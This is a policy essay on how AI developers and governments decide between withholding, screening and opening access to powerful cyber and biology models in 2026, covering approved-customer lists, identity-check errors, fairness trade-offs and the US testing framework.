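On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI announced a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and restricted it to a small group of customers at the administration's request. OpenAI gave names to the government, which responded with feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). The government had approved about 20 customers by then (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

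OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called this a short-term step that shouldn't become the default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and others. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, after further government testing.

The administration denies approving anything. A White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), and cited an executive order of 2 June that rules out compulsory licences for new models. But another official had told Axios in June that anything as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. OpenAI had also just seen the government shut down a competitor's product in an afternoon, so its cooperation was voluntary only in a narrow sense.

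A list of approved customers is a form of applicant screening, but the government published no criteria for approving Sol's customers and offered no appeal. A security firm left off the list couldn't learn whether officials thought it was dangerous, disliked it, or had never heard of it.

### Rules that nobody can apply

Lutnick's order of 12 June was written as a targeted rule that left Americans free to use both models. Within five hours, Anthropic was withholding the models from everyone because it couldn't tell which users were American.

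Anthropic could have started checking whether its users were foreigners, but it couldn't have done so that evening. If a commercial identity check costs up to $2, as Wybitul estimates, checking 200 million people would cost up to $400 million. Some of the obvious documents, such as American driving licences, wouldn't show whether a user is a foreigner, because foreigners living in the United States can hold them.

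Even a perfect check of account holders would miss many users, because companies build Claude into their own software. An employee in Toronto may use that software without having an Anthropic account. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns businesses that they may also have to trace this indirect use, including requests from automated systems. The penalties for violations included criminal charges, so turning everything off was the only safe way to comply at short notice.

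The encryption rules avoided this problem for sellers because they also limited the product. Netscape could ship its browser with weak encryption to anyone, and had to check eligibility only for the strong version. Pharmacies could enforce limits on cold medicine because a clerk can ask for ID at the counter. Before a government restricts an AI model by type of user, it should find out whether the company can identify those users, and allow time to build the check if it can't. Otherwise the order will in effect ban everyone, and the government should assess it on that basis.

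### Nationality and risk

Even if Anthropic could have checked every passport, the order would have been a poor screen, because most of the world's honest users are foreign too.

In the earlier example, 50 of the 50,000 applicants for an exploit-writing model are criminals. If 90% of the criminals and 80% of the legitimate applicants are foreign (invented figures), barring foreigners has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 80%. It is the best choice only if the harm from one misuse is between 888 and 1,998 times the benefit to one legitimate user. With the earlier false-positive rate of 5%, the range was 56 to 9,490.

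Nationality is a better indicator of some risks than of others. A ban on foreign nationals would in principle cover nearly everyone who works for Chinese military intelligence, but such a service is also unusually able to obtain an American identity or recruit an American with an account. A British hospital's security team can't do either, so the ban would block the hospital more reliably than the spies. It would also do nothing about American criminals.

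The European Union had a clearer claim to access than most foreign users. Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Shutting out allies can also weaken American security, because flaws that European defenders miss may be in software that Americans use.

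The order even covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein points out that some of the researchers best placed to fix the safeguards could therefore have been unable to work on the model.

A rule aimed at particular countries or organisations would have matched the stated fear more closely. Anthropic already barred use from within China. Lutnick's letter of 26 June moved towards such a rule by letting foreign employees of approved organisations use Mythos 5. An Indian engineer at an approved American company could then use the most powerful hacking model available, while an American outside the approved organisations could not. A person's employer was probably a better guide than their nationality to whether they might misuse the model, though the approved organisations were still all American.

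## Who bears the cost of wrongful refusals

The June order would have shut out a British hospital's security team because of its nationality. Other screens turn away harmless people for reasons that have little to do with how they would use a capability, and some groups fail these checks far more often than others.

Screening can deny legitimate users the capability, make them prove who they are, and take away control over their personal data and some independence from whoever decides on access. The earlier sums included only the lost capability (v) and the company's running cost (c), so they understate the total burden.

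People who are wrongly refused can lose a substantial capability. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) credits Project Glasswing with helping to uncover more than 100,000 software flaws. Until August, organisations outside the programme couldn't use its model to search their own code.

Applying is hardest on small applicants, because the paperwork is the same whatever the size of the team. If an application takes ten hours, a freelancer loses more than a day's work, while a company seeking access for 75 testers spends eight minutes per tester.

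Approved users also give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance of their work in return for Claude without its filters. A tester's prompts may describe flaws that a client hasn't repaired yet, so a leak of those prompts would hurt the client too.

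A company's power to decide who gets access affects even the people it approves. A researcher whose work depends on access that a company can withdraw at its sole discretion has a reason to avoid criticising the company.

### Missing documents

More than 800 million people, about one in ten worldwide, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half of them are children whose births nobody registered. In sub-Saharan Africa about 80% of adults have an ID, but in nine countries fewer than 70% do. Women are often less likely than men to have one, and the gap reaches 20 percentage points in Niger.

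The World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset* found that adults in low-income countries who lacked an ID most often cited the documents required to get one (46%), the distance to a registration office (44%) or the cost (40%). None of these obstacles makes a person more likely to misuse an AI model.

Few of these adults would apply for permission to write exploits, so an ID check for that purpose would exclude far fewer than 800 million people. Lacking an ID would matter much more if AI companies required one for ordinary use. About 41% of adults without an ID already say they can't buy a SIM card.

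An ID isn't always enough to pass an online check. The World Bank estimates that 2.9 billion people have no access to a digital ID for online transactions. An applicant with only a plastic card or a passport usually has to photograph it and take a selfie, and software then checks whether the two faces match.

### Face-matching errors

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five such products. For the study, the General Services Administration, a US government agency, recruited 3,991 people to photograph their ID cards and themselves with their own phones. The best product rejected 10.5% of genuine users, three others rejected between 14% and 16%, and the worst rejected 53.1%.

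Two of the products treated all groups alike within the margin of error. Another rejected 15.8% of people overall, but more than 21% of Black participants and more than 21% of those with the darkest skin. The margins ranged from 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points, so the study could have missed smaller gaps.

Participants never learned whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again with a better photo. Real applicants could usually retry, so fewer would be locked out. But if a company used the best of these products and allowed only one try, its false-positive rate would be at least 10.5%, about twice the 5% in the exploit-writing example. Screening would then beat open release only if the harm from one misuse were more than 117 times the benefit to a legitimate user, compared with 56 times at a 5% rate.

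The matching software is much more accurate than this on good photographs. FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises NIST tests in which the best system of January 2025 missed 0.13% of genuine matches. So most of the rejections in the government trial probably came from bad photos, the document check, or the test that a selfie shows a live person. Bad photos can still affect some groups more than others. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives the examples of poor lighting on dark skin and a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person.

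NIST found much larger gaps between groups in false matches, where software mistakes two different people for the same person. Among the ten best systems, false matches were on average about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. Some of this difference may come from mislabelled photos. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told FAS that the racial gap in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5.

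A false face match causes a wrongful refusal when a company compares each new applicant with the people it has banned. When the software compares a selfie with a passport, a false match lets an impostor in instead. Suppose the ban list contains 1,000 people of the applicant's sex, age group and region, and the chance of a false match in each comparison is one in a million for Eastern Europeans and 23 in a million for West Africans. About 0.1% of honest Eastern Europeans and 2.3% of honest West Africans would then match somebody on the list. A human reviewer would catch some of these mistakes, but FAS warns that the software is often better than people at telling faces apart.

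### Freelancers, small firms and foreigners

A freelance tester who can prove their identity still can't get exploit-writing access from Anthropic or OpenAI, because both give it only to organisations. A new two-person firm can apply, but may lack the accreditation or the year of business records that Anthropic asks for. There is a reason to favour established firms, since they have contracts and a reputation to lose. But screening for how established a firm is can also exclude new firms, most of which are harmless.

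Anthropic prefers evidence it can verify independently, which also favours applicants from countries with searchable public registries. An honest firm elsewhere may have equally good documents that Anthropic can't check. Under a rule like the June order, which excluded foreign nationals altogether, such a firm couldn't even submit them.

### Account closures in banking

When the law makes companies responsible for their customers, they may drop whole groups of them. Some banks have done this in response to know-your-customer rules, which are meant to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. The US Treasury defines this practice, called de-risking, as ending or restricting relationships with broad categories of customers "indiscriminately", without analysing each customer's risk, according to Columbia Law School's *Treasury Publishes Study on De-Risking*.

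According to the law firm Orrick (2023), the Treasury's 2023 study found that this happened most often to small and medium-sized money-transfer firms, which immigrants use to send money home. Charities working in dangerous places also suffered. Research commissioned in 2015 by Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found much the same pattern, according to National Law Review's *FCA investigates bank account closures including PEP customers*.

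The incentives explain a lot of this. A bank gains by keeping a customer only if

profit from the customer > cost of checks + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

A bank that decides whether to keep a customer by comparing revenue with costs leaves out what the customer loses if the account is closed. If a money-transfer firm brings in $5,000 a year and the extra checks cost $8,000, the bank is better off dropping it, even if the firm is honest. Thomson Reuters reports that banks told the Treasury they tend to avoid a class of customer that could expose them to enforcement. The law firm Davis Polk complains in *Treasury Department publishes its first de-risking strategy* that the Treasury played down the government's part in this. The complaint seems fair, because the government sets the penalties.

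Immigrants may be losing bank accounts for a newer reason, the Trump administration's immigration policies. *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* (Berry, 2026) reports that more than 20,000 American consumers had their accounts closed abruptly in the months before June 2026, and that experts believe banks were responding to these policies.

Customers can also fail individual checks for reasons unrelated to crime. The FCA's *UK Payment Accounts Access and Closures* (2024) describes charities that struggled to fit roles such as treasurer into a bank's application form, and people who couldn't show a common document such as a utility bill. Some banks turned away people with learning disabilities, assuming they needed someone with power of attorney.

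Vague grounds for refusal make abuse hard to detect. The FCA found no evidence that banks had closed accounts over customers' political views, but it cautioned that the banks' records were poor. In October 2026 an American regulator, the OCC, reached a different conclusion about the biggest US banks. Law360's *OCC Says Big Banks Cut Off Customers Over Reputation Risk* reports that the OCC found policies on "reputational risk" had disadvantaged numerous customers because of their ideological views. The regulators examined different banks, so both could be right.

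Britain limits the damage by requiring nine banks to offer a free basic account, which they can refuse for only a few reasons. Customers had about 7.4 million of these accounts in June 2023. Anthropic does something similar for AI users by passing blocked requests to a weaker model, though no law requires it.

If a government fined an AI company for each criminal it admitted but never for a wrongful refusal, the company would have the same incentive as a bank to turn away doubtful customers. Checking a small security-testing firm in a country with a reputation for cybercrime might cost the company more than the firm would pay it.

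### Why fairness measures conflict

When the base rate of misuse differs between groups, an imperfect screen can't be equally accurate for every group by every measure of accuracy, even though equal accuracy seems a reasonable requirement.

The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely an American defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have had a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and a formula connects these base rates to the errors. In the terms of access screening,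 it is

false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − a) ÷ a × s

where p is the group's base rate, a is the share of refusals that are correct, and s is the detection rate. If a and s are the same for two groups but p differs, the false-positive rates must differ too.

Suppose two groups apply for access to an AI capability, and 0.1% of applicants in the first group and 0.2% in the second are malicious. In each group, the screen detects 90% of the malicious applicants, and 2% of the applicants it refuses are malicious.

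| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Malicious applicants | 100 | 200 |
| Malicious applicants refused | 90 | 180 |
| Legitimate applicants refused | 4,410 | 8,820 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 2% | 2% |
| False-positive rate | 4.4% | 8.8% |

An honest person in group B is twice as likely to be refused as one in group A, because of what a few other members of group B do. If the company lowered group B's false-positive rate to 4.4% and still caught 180 malicious applicants, 3.9% of its refusals in group B would be correct, compared with 2% in group A, so it would be refusing people in group A on weaker evidence. If it instead kept 2% of refusals correct in both groups, it would catch only 45% of group B's malicious applicants, and 110 would get in instead of 20.

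*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues against making equal false-positive rates the goal, partly because worse predictions can sometimes produce them. For example, a company could ignore what it knew about each applicant in one group and assign them all the group's average risk. If that average was low enough, the company would refuse nobody in the group, so both the false-positive rate and the detection rate for that group would be zero.

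This is a good reason not to judge a screen by its false-positive rates alone. But those rates are still honest applicants' chances of being refused. Better evidence would help both groups without this trade-off. If 10% of refusals were correct instead of 2%, the false-positive rates would be about 0.8% and 1.6%. Group B's rate would still be twice as high, but the gap would shrink from 4.4 percentage points to 0.8.

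The example also assumes that the company knows the base rates of misuse. In practice it knows only whom it has caught, which depends on whom it investigated. If it investigates applicants from one country more closely, it will find more misuse there, even if the true rates are equal.

### Choosing winners in cybersecurity

Access decisions also affect who succeeds in business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued in June that a cybersecurity company's advantage used to come mostly from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also depends on which models it can use. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with access could find flaws that its competitors missed and win their customers.

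Early access favoured large American companies. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, count 12 major technology firms among the launch partners of Anthropic's Glasswing, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and the cloud business of Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. OpenAI's programme was open to a wider range of companies and to independent professionals. Federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved in either programme.

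Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt accept that the partners' work benefits everyone who uses their software. But outsiders can't easily tell how much partners were chosen because of need and how much because of lobbying or business ties.

Anthropic has since addressed several of the complaints. Its three-tier programme is open to many more security teams, and individuals can apply for the lowest tier. The $35 million in credits for open-source security will go to organisations that repair widely used projects, automate that work, or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large grants, so most volunteer maintainers won't get one directly. They may gain more from OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October to give open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). The same day, Anthropic announced a programme that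 provides engineers as well as models to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

Hospitals and utilities may need engineers as much as they need access to the models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and many hospitals and utilities lack the staff to repair the flaws it finds.

Building Mythos into security companies' products helps such organisations because they can buy those products without passing a check themselves. It doesn't help the security companies that Anthropic leaves out, and if anything it strengthens the kingmaker complaint, since the chosen suppliers can now sell something their competitors can't.

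### Is withholding fairer?

Withholding appears to avoid these problems. Nobody has to show a passport, and no company decides which competitors get access. Every legitimate user is refused, so the false-positive rate is 100% for every group. For two small testing firms competing for the same customers, a model that neither can use is fairer than one that only the better-connected firm can use.

But developers that withhold a capability from "everyone" rarely withhold it from themselves, their staff or their government. The US government got early access to Gemini 4 Argon while the public waited, and Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview after deciding it was too dangerous to release. Removing a capability from a model's weights comes closer to equal treatment, because the developer loses it too. Even then, a well-funded laboratory can train the knowledge back in more easily than a small one.

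Withholding a model from everyone can still hurt some people more than others. Suppose a bank's security team would find 90 serious flaws without the model and 100 with it, while a rural clinic would find 10 without it and 60 with it. Without the model, the bank would miss 10 flaws it could have found, and the clinic would miss 50. Unlike the bank, the clinic probably can't hire more testers to find them.

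The clinic may still be better off if the model stays private, because the clinic is also an easier target for criminals who would otherwise use the model. That can be a good reason for withholding the model, but on the grounds that withholding does less harm rather than that it is fairer.

### Remedies and their cost in detection

Most ways of reducing wrongful refusals also admit a few more malicious users. Such a remedy is worth having if the benefit to the additional legitimate users exceeds the harm done by the additional malicious ones plus the cost of running it.

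According to Parallel Parliament's *Bank Services*, Britain changed its law in June 2025 to require banks to give at least 90 days' notice before closing an account, with a sufficiently detailed and specific explanation. The government's original plan made an exception where an explanation would be unlawful (Regulation Tomorrow, *Payment account contract termination and freedom of expression*, 2023). American banks may explain a closure but may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. Pratt wants to make explanations compulsory there too (*Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, 2026).

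An AI company can give some reasons for refusal with almost no loss in detection. An applicant who learns that a certificate has expired can send a new one, and a criminal gains little from knowing this. Telling an applicant which phrases tripped a classifier is riskier. If giving reasons lowered the false-positive rate for the exploit-writing model from 5% to 3%, but also lowered the detection rate from 90% to 88%, the company would admit 999 more legitimate users and one more criminal from the 50,000 applicants. The change is worthwhile if the harm from one misuse is less than 999 times the benefit to one legitimate user. It makes sense for an AI company to copy the British explanation but not the notice period, since a criminal could do a lot of harm with 90 more days of access.

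**Appeals to an outside body.** A British customer who disagrees with a bank can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service. According to the FCA, the service has a dedicated team for account closures that can examine sensitive evidence without alerting a suspect, and it can order a bank to reopen an account. This protects detection much better than giving every applicant the full evidence. The main drawbacks are the expense and the occasional criminal who wins an appeal. The terms of Anthropic's programme include no equivalent. As with gun checks, an appeal helps only people who have time to make one.

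Screeners can refuse fewer legitimate applicants by offering several routes to proof. A person without a passport might offer a reference from a known researcher, a record of reporting flaws, or an interview. According to the World Bank, at least 60 countries let people register for an ID without the usual documents. But criminals may try every route too. Suppose two routes each stop 90% of criminals and 5% of legitimate applicants, and everyone who fails one tries the other, with independent results. The share of legitimate applicants refused access falls from 5% to 0.25%, but the share of criminals stopped also falls, from 90% to 81%.

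For the exploit-writing model, a second route lowers the point at which screening beats open release from 56 to about 3, and the point at which withholding beats screening from 9,490 to about 5,245. It is therefore a clear improvement for moderately dangerous capabilities but a worse idea for the most dangerous ones. Telling the reviewers on one route about failures on the other would recover some of the lost detection.

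With privacy-preserving credentials, a trusted organisation could check a passport once and issue a digital credential that proves the holder is real without giving the AI company a name. The credential could produce the same pseudonym each time its holder applied to that company, so a banned user couldn't simply return. Detection at the application stage need not get worse. But investigators couldn't trace a user to a named person unless the issuer could reveal the name under a court order, and some criminals would be less afraid of getting caught. The credential also wouldn't hide what users ask the model, and it wouldn't help people who have no ID.

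Publishing refusal rates by group should barely weaken detection, because averages contain very little that a criminal could use. The rates have to be comparable, though. The FCA found that banks' apparent refusal rates for basic accounts differed largely because the banks recorded applications differently. Many banks couldn't say how many customers in a particular business sector they had turned away, because they had never collected the data.

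Asking every applicant about race or disability would add to the personal data at risk. AI companies could instead test their checks on paid volunteers, as the American government did with the face-matching products. In that study, participants described themselves, the suppliers had to delete the participants' data within 24 hours, and the university researchers received only records without names. AI companies could include freelancers, new firms and people with unfamiliar foreign documents in a similar test, and report the share of each group they wrongly refused.

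## Proposed rules for choosing between withholding and screening

Before designing a fair screen, a developer has to decide whether to put a capability behind one, open it to everyone, or keep it private. Three published proposals offer rules for that decision, one for AI misuse in general, one for hacking, and one for AI tools for biology.

### Three proposals

Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on a capability are justified when later defences work badly, the harm from misuse is large, and restricting the capability need not block much legitimate use. For example, cities are very difficult to protect from nuclear missiles, so governments try to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons.

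For AI that can design toxins, they suggest hosting the model, blocking any output above a set level of toxicity, and letting researchers who work on countermeasures apply for the blocked results. This is screening, even though chemical weapons are their clearest case for a restriction.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a scheme for hacking in 2025. As IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* explains, it has three categories:

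- **Promote access:** developers spread lower-risk capabilities widely, including by open release.
- **Manage access:** developers control who gets medium-risk capabilities and give priority to chosen defenders.
- **Deny by default:** only a few selected defenders get the highest-risk capabilities, which are comparable to those of a nation state's hackers.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, sorts tools into four levels of risk and matches each level to a type of user.

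| Risk level | Who can download the full model | Who can use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

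To count as legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution. To show a reason for using the tool, the user also needs firmer proof of identity, such as a video call or government ID, and evidence that they belong to the scientific community. To verify a specific project, the developer might check a grant document or call a colleague of the user who knows the plans. If the tool is hosted, the check can be one level less strict, because the host can monitor use and keep safeguards in place.

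None of the four levels excludes everyone, and even "deny by default" normally gives a few defenders access. The hacking and biology proposals are therefore mostly rules about how strictly to screen users.

### Five questions

The proposals use different terms, but five questions cover most of what they consider.

| Question | Anderljung and Hazell | IAPS | Carter and Butchello |
|---|---|---|---|
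| How bad and how reversible is the worst misuse? | A main condition | Judged mostly by the model's hacking skill | Judged by what the tool could help someone design |
| Can defenders respond in time? | A main condition | The main reason to favour defenders | Barely considered |
| Are legitimate users few and verifiable? | Matters only for targeting | Developers select the defenders | Determines who gets access at each level |
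| Can the dangerous part be separated from the useful part? | A main condition, as part of targeting | Considered, through technical limits | Considered, through safeguards on hosted tools |
| Is the capability available elsewhere? | A restriction may still help | A reason to open access | Considered indirectly |

Withholding a capability from everyone makes more sense when the harm would be irreversible or defences would be slow to develop, while screening makes more sense when the developer can verify users. If the developer can separate the dangerous part of a capability, it can withhold only that part. Neither restriction achieves much if the same capability is freely available elsewhere.

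The hacking and biology proposals measure harm less directly than the general one. A model's skill at hacking is easier to test than the damage a criminal would do with it, but testing that skill doesn't show whether the victim could recover. Carter and Butchello accept that risk also depends on how likely someone is to use a tool successfully. They offer a list of misuse scenarios and three warning signs because many developers lack the expertise to judge this likelihood. The signs are new experimental data, designs unlike anything in nature, and predictions that work across many organisms. The first is partly a test of availability, since anyone can train a model on public data.

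Having few legitimate users can favour either screening or withholding. It makes careful checks affordable, but it also reduces the total benefit of letting people in. In the exploit-writing example, withholding became better than screening when the harm from one misuse was more than 9,490 times the benefit to one legitimate user. If only 500 legitimate people applied, along with the same 50 criminals, that threshold would fall to 95. The screen would have to catch about 99.9% of the criminals, instead of 90%, to bring the threshold back to 9,490.

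### Three capabilities compared

The five questions give quite different answers for reviewing code, writing exploits and giving advice on making a pathogen more transmissible.

| | Reviewing code for flaws | Writing working exploits | Making a pathogen more transmissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst misuse | Break-ins, mostly repairable | Many break-ins, some with lasting harm | An epidemic, which nobody can undo |
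| Defenders' response | Fast, since a model can often write the repair | Slower, since users must install the repair | Slowest, since vaccines take a long time |
| Legitimate users | Nearly every programmer | Security testers, many of them verifiable | A small number of scientists, mostly verifiable |
| Dangerous part separable? | Partly, by blocking exploits | Barely, from ordinary programming | Partly, at a cost to virology |
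| Available elsewhere? | Yes, for ordinary flaws | Probably within months | Uncertain |
| Best fit | Open access | Screening | Withholding from the public, with rare exceptions at most |

**Reviewing code** should normally be open. An identity check would burden millions of programmers to stop a few criminals, who could get similar help from another model. Anderljung and Hazell's conditions therefore aren't met, and under the hacking scheme code review is a capability to promote. The exception is a model that is far better than anything attackers have, as Claude Mythos Preview was in April. Giving defenders a few months' head start was a good reason to restrict that model temporarily, but it isn't a reason for lasting restrictions on code review.

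**Writing exploits** belongs under managed access. The harm can be large and police often can't reach the attacker, but backups and repairs limit the damage, and security firms can document their work. In one version of the access scheme for hacking, a small security firm or independent researcher could have a model write a demonstration exploit, but not have it plan an attack on a particular target. This is close to the tiers Anthropic and OpenAI already use. A model that could carry out a state-level attack by itself would be in the strictest category.

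**Advice on transmissibility** meets Anderljung and Hazell's conditions most clearly. The biology framework covers tools trained on biological data, not general chatbots, so it applies here only by analogy. Its nearest example is a level 4 model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments. A scientist with a suitable project could download that model under a licence that forbids sharing it.

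That seems too permissive for a capability this dangerous, because a scientist's copy could leak and nobody could recall it. Carter and Butchello also mention a safer arrangement, in which scientists work with the model on protected computers that don't allow downloads. A chatbot developer could similarly refuse such advice to the public and make exceptions only for individual projects that someone outside the laboratory has reviewed. Nobody has published a detection rate for this kind of check, so it is hard to say whether even those exceptions would be worth the risk.

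Controls on data could supplement these checks. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) treats the biology framework and a separate proposal to control pathogen data as complementary. If the most dangerous data stays scarce, a malicious scientist who is refused access to a tool will find it harder to build another.

### The main disagreements

Wybitul wants broad access with graduated checks, because developers could then give verified users answers they would otherwise have to refuse everyone. People who prefer a small trusted group worry that every added user is a possible leak, and that small organisations often protect their accounts badly. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's programme important but limited in scope, and want the federal government to help expand such efforts.

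The choice between withholding and screening depends mostly on how much harm one stolen account can do. Graduated checks on users therefore make more sense for hacking, and limiting access to a very small group makes more sense for the most dangerous biology.

A small group also tends to favour applicants whom reviewers already recognise. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy are often biased towards rich, established institutions, particularly at the expense of researchers in the Global South. Some experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person, not just software, to judge each applicant's evidence.

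Supporters of open access have a point when they argue that attackers won't wait for defenders to pass a check. IAPS says malicious users face fewer legal and practical constraints, so they may adopt AI faster than hospitals and utilities do. When attackers already have an equally good model, a restriction mainly hinders people who follow the rules.

If the best model is still private, opening it to everyone gives attackers a better tool on the same day as defenders. IAPS shares this worry and concludes that defenders should get access first. This works only for defenders someone has identified, so a small clinic that nobody thought to include has to wait with the public.

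A third dispute is about who has to prove what before a release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic has proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator couldn't block a release.

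The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, as they often are in biology. In the earlier example of a biology model, no test could show whether open release or withholding was better. Such a model stays private if the developer has to prove that it is safe, and becomes public if the government has to prove that it is dangerous.

When the worst outcome is an epidemic, wrongly releasing a model is much worse than wrongly delaying it, which is a strong reason to put the burden of proof on the developer. Applying the same rule to every capability would be a mistake, because it would hold up code-review tools that mostly help defenders, and small developers might not be able to afford the tests. Developers can reverse a release only when the model is hosted, so they should have to provide stronger evidence before publishing weights.

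### Who decides and what changes a decision

The sorting proposals leave most decisions to developers. IAPS would have the government test models, fund research, give technical guidance and reward companies that help important defenders, while developers set the terms of access. In the biology framework, the developer or the platform that hosts the tool decides. Anderljung and Hazell address developers, legislators, regulators and social media platforms, but don't give any of them final authority.

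A developer knows its own model best, but it profits from releasing the model and doesn't bear most of the harm from misuse. A government can consult secret intelligence and consider the interests of the whole public, but the shutdown of Fable 5 in June shows that it can also act abruptly on weak evidence. None of the three proposals gives the decision to an independent body. The closest equivalent is the Pathogen Data Board that Bloomfield and colleagues want, which would control data rather than models.

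The proposals are also vague about when a capability should change category. The table includes the plans with a government role for comparison.

| Plan | Who decides on access | Reasons to tighten it | Reasons to loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and Hazell | No single body | Harm grows, or later defences fail | Later defences improve |
| IAPS | The developer | The model becomes better at hacking | Open models catch up, or defenders repair old flaws |
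| Carter and Butchello | The developer or host | The tool gains new data, novel designs or wider scope | The developer hosts the tool, or experts revise its risk level |
| Anthropic's proposal | The government can block release | The model fails a test | The model passes |
| US testing framework | The developer, with government advice | The model passes a secret threshold | Not public |

Under the hacking scheme, independent researchers would probably be among the first to lose access if a model suddenly became much more capable. This makes sense for security, because they are numerous and hard to supervise. But people who find flaws in open-source software would then lose access just when attackers might be about to get a similar model.

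None of the proposals for choosing between withholding and screening sets a numerical threshold or a date that would force a review. NTI plans to define its risk tiers more clearly and build a platform to demonstrate managed access. A developer could commit to reviewing a restriction whenever an open-weight model matches the restricted model on a relevant test. Without such a commitment, a temporary restriction can easily outlast its purpose, as happened with export-grade encryption.

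### The US testing framework

The United States has a testing framework for powerful models, but it is voluntary and mostly secret. President Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the process works like this:

1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
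2. The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order says that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence for new models. It counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as Forlini (2026) describes in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, so the public could wait longer.

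The administration finished the framework at the start of August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and doesn't clearly define either term. During a review, the developer has to limit its employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs. The framework explicitly doesn't restrict open models after release. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on hacking, many of the abilities that the government tests will soon be available in models it doesn't test.

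Leaving the test voluntary also means failing it has no automatic consequence. A developer could learn that its model is dangerous and release it anyway, although after the shutdown of Fable 5, few companies would expect the government to do nothing.

The White House discussed the framework with companies on 4 August but didn't publish it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an official gave no immediate details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. According to Fortune (2026), the public and much of the industry don't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners.

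Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy helps the large companies that have seen the text, and notes that open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the defence think tank RUSI, argues that, more broadly, questions about access are moving out of open politics and into national security.

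There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Anderljung and Hazell observe that a restriction can work better when people don't know its details, just as speed cameras work better when drivers don't know where they are. This justifies hiding the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold, but not how the government chooses partners or how a company can contest a decision.

The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four government offices on 1 September to obtain information about the framework, its legal basis and the participating companies (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

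The independence of government testing is also in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House has had staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre report to it informally. If the same officials negotiate with AI companies, promote the industry and oversee the tests, outsiders have little reason to trust a favourable result they can't see.

Other parts of the June order favour wider access and later enforcement. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures fit Anderljung and Hazell's view that restrictions on capabilities should supplement later defences.

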